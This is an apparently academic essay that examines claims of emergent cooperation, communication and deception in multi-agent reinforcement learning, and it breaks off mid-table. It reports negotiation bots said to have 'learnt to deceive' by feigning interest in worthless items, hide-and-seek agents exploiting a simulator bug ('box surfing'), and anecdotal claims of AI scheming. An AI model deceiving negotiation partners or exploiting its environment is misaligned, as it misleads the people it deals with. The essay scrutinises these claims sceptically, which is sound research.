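At first the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders began pushing boxes together and locking them to make forts. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the forts. Within another 10 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. The researchers expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, seekers were using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and then riding the box to the fort. This "box surfing", as the researchers called it, works because the simulator lets an agent push itself along while standing on the box it is holding. The hiders responded by locking every box before building their forts.

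These strategies did appear, and the researchers tracked most of them by measuring how far boxes and ramps moved and counting how many the agents locked. The paper also says that agents "intentionally change their environment" and that hiders divide their labour. To support the claim about labour, it reports that teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. Two hiders that ignored each other would probably also lock more boxes than one, so a better comparison would use a team whose members cannot observe each other.

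Baker and colleagues recognised that watching agents would become impractical as environments grew, so they tested theirs on five new tasks. They compared these agents with networks that started from random weights and with agents trained to seek out unfamiliar situations, called "explorers" in the table.

| Test | Task | How the hide-and-seek agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes go left or right behind walls, then predict how many went each way | Slightly worse than the explorers |
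| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both comparison groups |
| Sequential lock | Discover the right order for locking four boxes | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as random starting weights, but slightly slower learning |

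The hiders learned the shelter task slightly more slowly than networks that started with no training. This is the most surprising result, because anyone who had watched the hiders build forts would expect them to have an advantage. What they had learned about forts did not carry over easily to protecting a cylinder.

In the counting test, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained a small classifier to read the number of boxes from its memory layer. For comparison, they did the same with a frozen random network. Agents from the first stage, which could only run and chase, did much better than every baseline. Agents from later stages lost this ability, although they locked boxes before a game began. On the two building tasks, first-stage agents did about as well as those from later stages. Performance improved with the stages only on the memory and navigation tasks. On lock and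 return, agents from the last stage did 20% better than agents from the first.

The agents may have had the skills people saw in them despite these mixed results. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were tied to the details of hide-and-seek and hard to retrain. They also reset each network's final layer before testing, which would erase anything stored there. A good result would be ambiguous too, since an agent might learn a new task faster because it already processes positions and walls well. But the tests show that it is unsafe to infer a general skill such as "building shelters" from a recording of one game.

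### The bots that drifted from English

In the third case, the agents used words. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes bots built at Facebook that bargained over five to seven books, hats and balls. Each bot had its own private values for the items, adding up to 10. After exchanging messages, each bot stated the final division, and both scored zero if their statements conflicted. The researchers first trained the bots to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then trained them further by reinforcement learning.

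When Lewis and colleagues let both bots learn during this second stage, the language moved away from English. The paper mentions this only to explain why the researchers kept one bot fixed and gave the other an update on human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. The resulting bots could bargain with people, few of whom seemed to realise that they were talking to machines. Facebook's announcement, *Deal or no deal*, presented the bots' ability to negotiate as the news.

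The press reported the work differently. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* summarised a Fast Company article in which Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, explained that the bots got no reward for sticking to English. According to BOOM's *How the story of Facebook shutting its AI*, several news agencies reported between 30 July and 1 August 2017 that Facebook had shut down its AI because the bots had started using a non-human language, and one headline mentioned Frankenstein. Kahn (2026), in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic*, reports that the researchers changed the set-up because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, not out of fear, and that the research continued.

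Batra's explanation is easy to see in the training rule. After each dialogue, the algorithm adjusts the probability of every word the learning bot produced, giving the word at position t a weight of

γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)

Here r is the bot's score, μ is its average score so far, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. If a bot scores 8 when its average is 6, a word ten places before the end gets a weight of about 1.2 and becomes more likely in similar situations, whether or not an English speaker would use it there. A fixed partner that learned from people limits how odd the wording can get, because it has only learned to respond to messages like the ones people write. A partner that is still learning can adjust to the odd wording, which then earns reward regularly. English becomes one of many codes that would work, just as either code works in David Lewis's signalling game.

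Later researchers named this problem language drift and reproduced it in other tasks. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) describes a speaker and a listener adapting to each other until their habits work only for that pair, and notes that the same happens to policies that don't involve language.

 

*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) found that training a translation system on reward alone made its word choices flatter and more repetitive. Rewarding it for likely-sounding sentences improved its grammar somewhat, but the words still lost their original meanings.

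This work bears on how to read the famous transcript. Poetry Foundation reprinted lines in which one bot says that balls "have zero to me" and then keeps repeating "to me". Kahn describes such messages as efficient shorthand and translates "i i can i i i everything else" as an offer to take three items and leave the rest. Kahn may be right, but the repetition could also be a by-product of training on reward. To find out, researchers would have to change the number of repeats and see whether the partner agrees to a different division.

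Language drift does not always make agents more efficient. In *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) repeatedly copied an agent, trained the copy on the task for a while, and then trained the original to imitate samples of the copy's output. This reduced drift and improved task performance in both a simple signalling game and a translation game.

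### A claim of deception

Lewis and colleagues also wrote that their agents had "learnt to deceive". They found numerous cases in which a bot showed interest in an item worthless to it and later gave the item up as a supposed compromise. They added that deceit requires hypothesising about another agent's beliefs.

In the paper's example, the bot values two hats at 5 points each and the other items at nothing. It first offers the ball in return for everything else. After a refusal, it asks for only the hats and gets its full 10 points. The only evidence that it was interested in the worthless books is the phrase "everything else" in its first offer. People often open a negotiation by asking for more than they need, and the bot had learned from thousands of human negotiations.

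The bot in the example also planned ahead by generating ten possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the highest expected score. An excessive opening demand could score highest simply because good deals tended to follow it in the simulations. Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the tactic occurred. It would also help to know how often the version that only imitated people asked for worthless items. If it did so equally often, the training for reward and the planning had added nothing.

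Lewis and colleagues give a quite different explanation for why the same bot sometimes began a message with "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. They suggest that such messages often came at the end of human dialogues, so the bot had learned that they tend to lead to acceptance. A similar explanation might well cover the supposed deception.

### Clips, training runs and names

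One of the hide-and-seek illustrations shows a hider dragging a box out of a corner and passing it to its teammate. Baker and colleagues call this evidence of sophisticated coordination. They may be right, but a single clip cannot show how often hiders pass boxes. In 380 million games, an accident that happens once in a million games would happen about 380 times. Counting box passes in randomly chosen games would address this problem, especially if the researchers also counted how often a hider moves a box near a teammate that then ignores it.

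Summerfield and colleagues find a similar reliance on anecdotes in claims of AI scheming, and add that researchers worried about rogue AI may be prone to over-interpret what they see. Selection can get worse once examples reach the public. In early 2026, screenshots spread that appeared to show bots on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, asking for private channels. Kahn reports that a researcher linked two of the three most viral screenshots to people marketing messaging apps, and that the third showed a post that did not exist.

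The number of training runs matters too, because all the games played by one trained network are affected by the same chance events in its training. Baker and colleagues plot their six stages from three independent runs. Even if all three went through every stage, most runs might not, because three out of three would do so about 6% of the time if the overall rate were only 40%. The stages also depended on the environment, so "agents learn to build forts" is a claim about particular training conditions. When the researchers removed the interior walls and fixed the team size, they got only two stages, and in some versions the hiders ran around using boxes as movable shields.

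Choosing a measure before looking at the results stops researchers from picking whichever number looks best, but calling the measure "aggressiveness" or "counting" at that point builds in an untested interpretation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that even experts use intentional language that assumes the agency in dispute. Under McDermott's renaming test, the finding that agents fire more when apples are scarce still holds, while the claim that "smarter agents are more aggressive" depends heavily on the words "smarter" and "aggressive."

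With enough randomly chosen games and enough training runs, observers can establish that a behaviour occurs, how often, and under which conditions. But they could not tell whether the hider passes the box to its teammate or leaves it where a teammate usually turns up. Removing the teammate, or moving the teammate elsewhere, would help distinguish the two.

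## Experiments on food sharing and exchange

Experimenters can choose one agent's actions themselves, leave the other networks running and see how the other agents respond. Garbus and Pollack did this with the agents that drop fruit, in a foraging game they call the Trading Game. They also retrained agents under altered rules.

### The Trading Game

Four agents move around a grid. Each morning, five units of fruit appear in each of two patches on the left and five units of greens in each of two patches on the right. An agent can pick up all of one food on its square or put down half a unit. On every step it automatically eats 0.1 units of each food it carries, and it receives a reward of 1 if it eats both foods or 0.1 if it eats only one. Agents also get a bonus for gathering food, but only newly grown food, since they could otherwise earn the bonus by repeatedly dropping and picking up the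 same fruit.

Days and nights last 24 steps each. In the middle of the night, an agent on a dark square loses up to 10 points per step. A campfire in the centre keeps a 3-by-3 area bright enough to avoid the penalty. An agent has time to empty one patch before dark, but it would have to stay out for part of the night to collect the other food as well. Most agents therefore spend the night close together, each holding one kind of food, with nothing else to do.

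After about 10,000 training iterations, the agents foraged by day and returned to the fire at night. For roughly 45,000 more iterations, they ate what they had gathered and dropped food only occasionally, by accident. Exchange began at around 55,000 iterations, with half a unit over three nights. Thousands of iterations later, it settled at about nine units of fruit and nine of greens over three nights. The long period without exchange is a useful baseline for the later behaviour.

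In four of the five runs, the agents formed two pairs. The partners stood on separate squares and each dropped half a unit of food. They then changed places, picked up each other's food and went back. Garbus and Pollack call this DROP-SWAP. Each pair made about three swaps a night. A patch of five units lasts an agent 50 steps, slightly longer than a full day and night, and an agent that never trades earns a reward of about 4.8 from eating it. An agent that trades 1.5 units in three swaps eats both foods for 15 steps and its own food alone for another 20, which earns 17.

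### Cheats, outsiders and missing partners

Two agents could trade more simply by standing on the same square, where they could drop and pick up food without moving. Garbus and Pollack suspected that agents instead keep their distance so that each has time to take its food back if the other cheats. To test this, they made trained agents cheat in two ways. In the first, an agent dropped food, waited for its partner to do the same, and then picked its own food back up before going for the partner's. In the second, it dropped nothing and went straight for the partner's food.

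The experimenters tried both methods with every agent in the four runs. The partner always took its food back, returning to its original square if necessary, so these agents were probably not just discarding food they had no use for. But this does not show that they recognise cheating, because an agent would pass the test by following the rule "cross over if there is food on the other square, and otherwise pick up your own".

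Garbus and Pollack found the strength of this defence surprising, given the rewards. Half a unit of food feeds an agent for five steps, at a reward of 0.1 per step, so an agent cheated out of it loses 0.5. The loss comes only when the agent runs out of food, so discounting makes it smaller. A completed swap lets the agent eat both foods for five steps. Garbus and Pollack count this as 5, subtract 0.5 because the agent's own food runs out sooner, and get a gain of about 4.5. But the agent would have earned 0.1 on each of those five steps anyway, so the gain is closer to 4 unless it has food to spare. Either way, an agent gains at least eight times as much from a swap as it loses to a cheat.

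Garbus and Pollack infer that agents would probably not learn to guard their food so strongly unless guarding made their partners offer food in return. That may be right, but the game has no penalty for moving, and an agent at the campfire has little else to do, so saving 0.5 might be enough of an incentive. Researchers could check by training agents with a partner that offers food equally often whether or not the agents guard their own. If the agents still learned to guard it, they would not need the incentive of getting food in return.

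The pairs were much worse at dealing with outsiders. Garbus and Pollack noticed that pairs always left at least one empty square between them, and wondered if this protected them from theft. The researchers steered members of one pair into another pair's exchanges and took food from seven of the eight pairs. Some pairs ignored the outsider, while others would not start trading with an outsider next to them. Some lost food once and then stopped trading. A pair might guard against one outsider and let another steal from it.

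This is hard to reconcile with a general concept of theft, because an agent that tracked whether others could take its food should respond to anyone within reach. Garbus and Pollack suggest that a pair that learned to trade long before the other pair would have met more interference during training, and so would have learned more defences. They had no clear measure of defence to test this with.

They also kept each agent's usual partner away from the campfire to see whether the two agents left there would trade. Usual partners exchanged close to 4.5 units of each food over three nights, which Garbus and Pollack consider optimal. With a substitute partner, many agents exchanged nothing, some exchanged half a unit, and a few pairings came close to the optimum. So it would be inaccurate to describe many of these agents as trading with anyone who has the other food, though that description may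 fit a few.

The input design may explain part of this failure. The network receives each agent's position and food through a separate channel, so it can learn to respond to one partner's channel without learning anything about the others. Garbus and Pollack could have tested this by feeding the substitute's data through the usual partner's channel. If trade had resumed, the agents would have had a fairly general trading habit tied to one input.

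### Changing the supply of food and the cost of darkness

To find out why training produced exchange, Garbus and Pollack changed the game and trained new agents. They first made the food supply unequal, with six units in each patch of one food and four in each patch of the other. An agent eats at most 4.8 units of a food in a day and a night, so one that gathers six has 1.2 left over and can drop some of that surplus without losing anything.

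Early in training, agents with the abundant food gave a lot of it away, often getting nothing back. Agents with the scarce food then began to drop some of theirs, only in return, and DROP-SWAP followed. Return gifts can therefore explain why agents went on dropping food they could have used, but they did not start the dropping in these runs.

The final exchange rate was close to one for one, although Garbus and Pollack thought three to two would be the intuitive result. They do not explain the difference. The agents may have learned a routine in which each drops half a unit and they change places, with nothing in it that corresponds to a price.

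They also lowered the maximum night penalty from 10 to 3, and then to zero, with five runs at each level. With a maximum of 3, agents stayed out longer to gather both foods. They exchanged less, lost more total reward to the darkness, and earned less overall than agents trained with the maximum of 10. With no penalty, slightly more food moved between agents than at 3, but agents gave very little in return. Agents carrying different foods often came close to each other without swapping.

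Garbus and Pollack conclude that agents need long periods together at the campfire to discover exchange. But a lower night penalty also makes it easier for each agent to gather both foods itself, so it has less to gain from trading. Researchers could separate the two effects by removing the night penalty and putting difficult terrain between the food patches. Gathering both foods would still be hard, but agents would have no reason to meet at the fire.

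### The fifth run and "tolerated theft"

In the fifth run, the agents divided the patches unevenly. One agent, shown in pink, gathered a whole patch of greens. The blue and orange agents shared a patch of fruit, and the purple agent stayed out slightly late to collect both foods. At night, pink dropped some greens and moved towards blue. Orange went to the greens, and pink and blue swapped food without interference. This happened in every test game with the final networks.

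The dropped greens can be described in several ways that lead to different predictions. Garbus and Pollack call them an offering, a concession and bait. An observer might also say that pink was sharing food or getting rid of a surplus.

| Description | What it predicts | What the experiment showed |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Pink drops more greens when orange has none, or orange later gives something back | Pink did not wait for anything in return. Nobody varied how much food orange had. |
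| Bait | Greens draw orange away whoever puts them there, and their position matters | Orange went to the greens. Nobody moved them or placed them by hand. |
| Concession | Orange leaves the trade alone once it has been fed, wherever the food was | Orange got in the way when pink gave it nothing. Nobody fed orange in another way. |
| Worthless surplus | Pink drops greens even when orange is absent, and stops when it runs short | Nobody tested either prediction. |

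To see whether the greens made a difference, a human took control of pink and withheld them. Orange moved into the space that pink and blue would have used for their swap. The human steered pink around it, and blue dropped some fruit. Orange then stepped onto the fruit's square and could have picked it up on its next turn, so the human took pink's greens back. Orange moved away again, and Garbus and Pollack suggest it may have done so to tempt the pair into another attempt.

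This is good evidence that the greens affect what orange does, but very little evidence of why pink drops them, because pink's network was no longer choosing its actions. To study pink, the experimenters should have controlled orange's actions and made them independent of the greens, much as in Ward and colleagues' test of intention. They could have kept orange away every night, or made it interfere whether or not it received food.

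Pink also attempted to trade with blue only after dropping greens for orange, so the human had to carry out the trade as well as withhold the food. Orange may therefore have been responding to the human's unfamiliar movements. A better comparison would have the human drop the greens as usual and then carry out the trade. Garbus and Pollack illustrate one sequence of interference and do not report how often it happened.

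Orange's interference may also have a simpler explanation. Orange had fruit and needed greens, and pink normally puts greens down when it trades. With no greens on the ground elsewhere, orange may have gone where they were likely to appear next. If the experimenters had placed greens by the fire themselves while pink was far away, they could have tested whether orange responds to the food or to who gives it.

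Training could favour the drop even if it worked only occasionally, because pink loses at most 0.5 in reward by dropping half a unit, and a swap with blue is worth about 4. Dropping the greens is therefore worthwhile if it saves as few as one swap in eight. Garbus and Pollack did not look inside pink's network, so they cannot say whether it tracked the risk of interference or only orange's position.

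Garbus and Pollack compare the behaviour to tolerated theft, a hypothesis about food sharing in animals and people. Under this hypothesis, an individual with plenty of food lets others take some because it isn't worth defending. Agents in the Trading Game can't fight or take food that another agent is carrying. Garbus and Pollack replace the harm from a fight with the loss of a chance to trade. The analogy is loose, because no agent takes the greens before pink has put them down.

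Kaplan, Schniter and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental Tests of the Tolerated Theft and Risk-Reduction Theories of Resource Exchange*, studied people in a game with separate actions for giving and taking food. Players could also resist an attempt to take their food, at a cost to both sides. Many began by taking food but shifted over time to giving it voluntarily and receiving food in return, although the instructions had not suggested this. Adding a "take" action to the Trading Game would allow a similar comparison between agents that give food and agents that merely fail to defend it.

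Something like tolerated theft also appeared in three of the ten runs with unequal supplies, bringing the total to four of the fifteen runs with the full night penalty. Garbus and Pollack needed up to four days of computing before a pair began to trade reliably, so many more trials would have taken a lot of computing time. But they tested the meaning of the greens on only one set of trained networks, and other runs may have produced the same pattern for different reasons.

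### Trade with the exchange built in

Johanson and colleagues built the exchange of goods into their environment, Fruit Market, where ten agents gather apples and bananas. Half are "Apple Farmers", which harvest apples easily but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting a banana tree. They receive a reward of 8 for eating a banana and 1 for eating an apple. The other half are "Banana Farmers", whose harvesting skills and rewards are the reverse. An agent can advertise any of 18 offers, such as three apples for two bananas. When two agents within four squares of each other make compatible offers, the environment swaps the fruit immediately, so neither can take the other's fruit without giving up its own.

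"Trade" is an accurate word for these swaps because the designers defined them as trades. The agents still had to learn when to make an offer and which offer to make. When apple and banana trees were equally common, the agents settled on trading one apple for one banana. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on three apples for two bananas. The rewards did not force these rates, since a farmer did better by trading at any available rate than by eating the fruit it harvested most easily.

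Other changes had less effect. When Johanson and colleagues raised the reward for eating apples, agents hardly changed how many they produced. When the researchers raised this reward only for Banana Farmers, the price did not rise, although the researchers had expected these agents to compete by offering more bananas. They call their results on supply and demand a partial success. In DeepMind's announcement, they wrote that agents "learn to make economically rational decisions about production, consumption, and prices", which is too strong for these results.

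The environment also helped to set the prices. If several offers are compatible, it gives priority to the most generous, so an agent can trade sooner by offering more. When Johanson and colleagues removed this rule and swapped fruit only if two offers matched exactly, trade almost disappeared in four of the 14 populations. With two or five times as many banana trees, an apple bought only 0.67 bananas, when it should have bought more than one. The agents' apparent skill at pricing therefore depended heavily on the designers' rule for matching offers.

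In another experiment, Johanson and colleagues replaced the offers with simpler actions. Agents could drop fruit on the ground or, in a separate version, give it to the nearest agent. The agents tried these actions a few times and then almost completely stopped using them. The researchers explain that an agent that has just dropped an apple gains most in the short term by picking it up and eating it, and an agent that gives fruit away gains nothing unless the other agent happens to give something back. The agents may never have experienced a useful exchange, though people might describe them as having learned to be selfish.

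Garbus and Pollack suggest that their agents succeeded with drops because they met the same partners repeatedly at the campfire. Fruit Market draws its ten players at random from a population of 16 and lets them roam for the whole game. Garbus and Pollack's explanation is plausible, but the two experiments also used different learning algorithms, rewards and penalties for moving, so comparing them cannot show that the campfire made the difference.

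Even with built-in offers, trade emerged only under favourable conditions. Agents in Fruit Market lose reward if they go too long without eating, which encourages them to keep some fruit in reserve. Without this hunger penalty, they carried less than one of each fruit on average and had little to trade. When Johanson and colleagues allowed each farmer to produce only the fruit it was good at harvesting, trade emerged without the penalty, but later than usual.

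In *History Matters* (2026), two agents took turns at being able to help each other, and each learned from its own rewards. Neither helped after 5,000 training games. When the researchers added a way to transfer money, both agents helped on all ten of their turns. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) instead builds reciprocity into the learning method. Its agents, called Reciprocators, are designed to influence other learners towards outcomes that benefit both, and the paper reports that they bring about cooperation and resist exploitation. In both studies, the designers supplied part of what an observer would call cooperation.

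### Does the giver respond to the receiver?

An agent may seem to choose who gets its food when it is only feeding whoever happens to be closest. Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution*, measured the difference. Their agents do not learn during their lifetimes. Each offspring inherits a slightly altered copy of its parent's network, and networks spread if the agents that carry them survive and reproduce. An agent can give energy to another agent directly in front of it. The researchers calculated

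selectivity = (feedings of own offspring ÷ all feedings) − (times facing own offspring ÷ times facing any agent)

Selectivity is measured against a baseline, which is the share of an agent's own offspring among the agents it faces. If offspring receive 60% of its feedings but also make up 60% of the agents it faces, its selectivity is zero. Taylor-Davies and colleagues found that agents fed others more, and more selectively, in runs where being fed extended infants' lives the most.

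They then removed the input that told agents which infants were their own and, in separate runs, placed newborns at random locations instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the relationship between the benefit of feeding and how selective it was, but the random birthplaces weakened it considerably more. "Parents recognise and feed their young" is therefore only part of the explanation, because much of the behaviour depended on where the young were born. Garbus and Pollack could have used a similar baseline for pink by comparing how often orange was the nearest agent when pink dropped greens with how often it was nearest at other times.

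*The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2025) describes a task in which two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns a small reward for opening its own door, and both earn a larger one if both doors are opened. The first agent must therefore drop the key after using it. The second cannot tell whether anyone held the key before, so it cannot tell that it has received anything. Malenfant and Richards call the drop a gift, but the first agent gives up nothing, because it has no further use for the key and shares in the larger reward.

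In the basic version, every algorithm the researchers tested opened both doors less often than random agents did. Telling agents whether their door was open or whether they held the key did not help. But when the researchers added each agent's own last action to its input, agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method began to succeed much more often than chance, though not consistently. The added input contained nothing about the other agent. These agents learned to leave the key once they could keep track of their own actions.

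Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, separated seeing another agent's need from having a reason to act on it. One agent could eat food or pass it to a partner that had no actions of its own and so could never repay it. In some versions the first agent could see whether the partner's energy was low. In others, the partner's need affected the first agent's reward, which came from reducing

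D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner

where each D measures how far an agent is from its preferred energy level.

Agents rewarded only for their own energy rarely passed food, even when they could see that the partner needed it, because eating was always the better choice for them. Among agents rewarded for the partner's energy, those that could not see the partner's state passed food very often, including when the partner did not need it. Those that could see it passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low. The timing of the gifts, which a simple count would not capture, shows that these agents used information about the partner, although the designers had rewarded them for keeping it fed.

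*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) repeated this comparison with a hand-designed controller, so readers can inspect how the partner's need led to the agent's choice. The agent chose actions by predicting its own internal state, which the partner's distress could affect. When Sanyal cut this connection or supplied a false reading of the partner's energy, the agent stopped passing food. It kept passing food after a sham change that left the connection intact. The takeover of pink had no such control.

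Sanyal built the connection in, so the result does not show that training would produce one. Without the connection, seeing the partner's need could not have changed the agent's choice. In a second task, the agent had to fetch food and carry it along a corridor to the partner. When Sanyal raised the energy needed to stay alive and move, the agent delivered no food at any connection strength tested. The partner's distress still affected the agent's internal state, but an observer who only counted gifts would not have detected this.

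## Measuring influence through ordinary movement

Agents with no way to send messages can still inform each other by moving. If one agent moves towards an apple, another agent that cannot see the apple might learn where to go. To test for this, researchers measure how much one agent's actions depend on another's. The results are easy to misread, because two agents that react to the same thing will also appear to depend on each other.

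### A reward for changing what others do

In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in two games where an agent gets a reward of 1 for each apple it collects. In Cleanup, apples grow only if agents clean a river, and an agent can't pick apples while it is cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so a group that picks too quickly runs out.

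Some agents also received a reward for influencing others. Suppose agent k acts first and agent j responds. The influence of k's action a_k on j is

D_KL[ p(a_j | a_k, s_j) ‖ Σ p(a_j | ã_k, s_j) p(ã_k | s_j) ]

The first term gives the probabilities of j's actions, given what k did and what j observes, s_j. The second is the average of those probabilities over every action ã_k that k might have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take it. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two are, and is zero when they match. c is the sum of k's influence on every such j, and k's total reward is αe + βc, where e is its ordinary reward and α and β are weights. A later measure, the causal influence of communication, applies a similar comparison to messages.

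For example, suppose k moves half the time and stands still half the time, and j goes up with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stands still. On average, j goes up half the time, so k's influence when it moves is 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If k moved only one time in ten, j would go up 18% of the time on average, and k's influence when it moved would be about 1.79 bits. Averaged over k's actions, the measure equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions in that situation, which is how much knowing one action reduces uncertainty about the other.

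Groups trained without the influence reward reached a total reward of 89 in Cleanup and 485 in Harvest, while groups trained with it reached 190 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues write that influence agents beat the previous best results, 275 and 750, but no single version of these agents did so in both games.

In a video of Cleanup, a purple agent trained to influence others stands still unless it is going after an apple. The other agents wander while they wait for apples to grow. When the purple agent sets off towards an apple that a yellow agent can't see, the yellow agent's action probabilities change. At another moment, an agent that has been cleaning the river can't see whether apples have grown, but the purple agent isn't heading for the apple patch, which indicates that there are none. Jaques and colleagues call this a binary code and compare it to the waggle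 dance of bees.

The yellow agent's network received the purple agent's action as a separate input, even when the purple agent was out of view. This design gave the agents something close to a message channel, although it could carry only ordinary actions. This is therefore not quite a case of movement alone informing others.

### Was the signal emergent or designed?

Jaques and colleagues explicitly rewarded influence, but they didn't specify that walking should mean "apple" and standing still "no apple". The code was therefore emergent, although the researchers designed the pressure to develop one. In the highest-scoring setting for Cleanup, they also gave the influenced agents an influence reward, which encouraged those agents to respond.

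The purple agent would have walked to the apple anyway, since apples give a reward of 1. Its standing still when there are no apples is more interesting, because it makes the walking informative. Jaques and colleagues also trained agents that received each other's actions but got no influence reward. These agents collected fewer apples, but the comparison would be better evidence about signalling if the researchers had also counted how often these agents stood still when there were no apples. If they stood still as often as the purple agent did, its stillness would be a cue and not a signal.

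The reward also doesn't require influence to help anyone, as *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out. In a separate test, Jaques and colleagues put one agent in a box that another could open. An ordinary agent never opened it, while an agent rewarded for influence opened it in 88% of games. Locking a free agent in the box might have had just as much influence, so opening it isn't clear evidence of kindness. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewards an agent's effect on another's next state, so blocking a partner's path could also be rewarded.

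In another version, each agent had a second set of network layers trained to predict what the others would do next. The agent used these predictions to calculate its own influence reward, not to choose actions directly. Such an agent contains a model of its partners, but the designers trained it to have one.

### Pursuers that observe each other

Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, trained three pursuers to catch an evader without any message channel. Each pursuer observes every agent's position and heading and chooses only its own heading. The evader follows a fixed rule that sends it towards the widest gap between pursuers. An agent that leaves one edge of the map reappears at the opposite edge, so the evader can't simply run away. Pursuers get a reward of 50 for a capture and −0.1 on every other step.

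Untrained pursuers that are slower than the evader almost never catch it, so they get no reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore began with pursuers 20% faster than the evader and lowered their speed in stages to 40% of the evader's. Early in training, the pursuers also ran straight at the evader, which gave them experience of successful captures before they had to work together. When the researchers removed either part of this curriculum, the pursuers failed to learn the task.

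A pursuer's heading determines its next position, which its teammates observe before choosing their own headings. Grupen and colleagues call this an implicit signal. Their definition requires only that an agent's position generates the signal and that others detect it, and they chose it because it doesn't depend on intention. The definition therefore includes cues, since a pursuer may have taken its position for reasons other than its effect on teammates.

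The trained pursuers could still catch the evader when they moved at half its speed. Pursuers that had the same training but couldn't observe each other failed at 80% of its speed and below. They had learned fixed roles, with each always approaching from its own angle, so they coordinated without passing information during the chase. This gap is good evidence that observing teammates helps. A more direct test would give the pursuers that could observe each other false positions for their teammates and check whether their headings changed. Grupen's later work on concept-based policies does something close to this inside the network.

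The label "communication" was less stable than these results. *Low-Bandwidth Communication Emerges Naturally in Multi-Agent Learning Systems* (Grupen, Lee and Selman, 2020), an earlier version of the study, compared the pursuers with a hand-written "pincer" rule for surrounding the evader and stated that the rule did not support communication of this kind. The later paper lists the pincer as using implicit communication, although the rule's formula is the same.

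Grupen and colleagues measured signalling as the mutual information between one pursuer's action and a teammate's action on the next step. It reached 0.375 bits for the trained pursuers and at most 0.15 for the others. They describe this as information that the pursuers "exchange", but their formula leaves out the evader's position, so it also includes any dependence that arises because both pursuers are reacting to the evader.

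In one of Grupen and colleagues' own comparisons, "greedy" pursuers ran straight at the evader and ignored each other, so their score should have stayed as low as that of pursuers moving at random. It rose slightly at low speeds, which they call "phantom coordination". In one 60-step stretch, three greedy pursuers happened to form a triangle around the evader, which zigzagged between them while one pursuer kept switching direction to follow it.

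### Two predators following one prey

A small example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two predators, A and B, can move left or right, and the prey goes each way half the time. Each predator goes the same way as the prey with probability 0.9 and the wrong way otherwise, and ignores the other predator completely. Over 1,000 steps, the expected counts are:

| Prey's direction | Both go right | A right, B left | A left, B right | Both go left |
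|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 405 | 45 | 45 | 5 |
| Left | 5 | 45 | 45 | 405 |
| All steps | 410 | 90 | 90 | 410 |

An observer who ignores the prey sees only the bottom row. When A goes right, B goes right on 410 of 500 steps, or 82%. When A goes left, B goes right on only 18% of steps. The mutual information between their moves is about 0.32 bits, although neither predator has any effect on the other.

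The prey went right on 500 steps. A went right on 450 of those, and B went right on 405 of the 450. A went left on the other 50, and B went right on 45 of them. B therefore went right 90% of the time in both cases. When the prey went left, B went right 10% of the time, whichever way A went. Once we know the prey's move, knowing A's doesn't help us predict B's, so the mutual information between A's and B's moves, given the prey's, is zero.

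The 0.32 bits is not far below the highest figure for Grupen and colleagues' trained pursuers, 0.375 bits, though the comparison is rough because they measured headings one step apart. Their result need not be spurious, since greedy pursuers also follow the evader and scored no more than 0.15 bits. But some unknown part of the 0.375 bits probably comes from the evader.

Jaques and colleagues avoid this problem when they have access to j's network. They hold fixed what j observes and remembers, change only k's action, and calculate how j's probabilities would change. In the example, changing A's move would not change B's probabilities. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) similarly removes the effect of a shared target before measuring coordination, and warns that estimates of mutual information from limited data tend to be too high.

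An analysis that conditions on the prey can also miss real influence. If A drives the prey towards B, B's next move depends on A's, but only through the prey.

### Replacing a predator with a pendulum

Barton, Waytowich and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring collaborative emergent behavior in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, dealt with the shared prey by experiment. They used convergent cross mapping, a method from ecology that tests whether one time series can be recovered from another. If predator A influences predator B, B's path should contain traces of A's. The method takes a short stretch of B's path, finds other moments when B moved similarly, and uses A's positions at those moments to estimate A's position during the original stretch. If the estimates improve as more of the recording is used, this counts as evidence that A influences B.

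Three predators chased a prey whose top speed was 25% higher than theirs. There were three types of predator. "Chasers" accelerated straight at the prey. "Springs" did the same, but simulated springs pulled on them to keep their positions and speeds coordinated. The third type learned by MADDPG, a method that trains using every agent's state and actions. During testing, the researchers made one predator move like a double pendulum, ignoring the prey. Any influence it still had on the other predators could not come from a shared interest in the prey.

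| Predators | Mean reward | Influence of the pendulum on the others |
|---|---|---|
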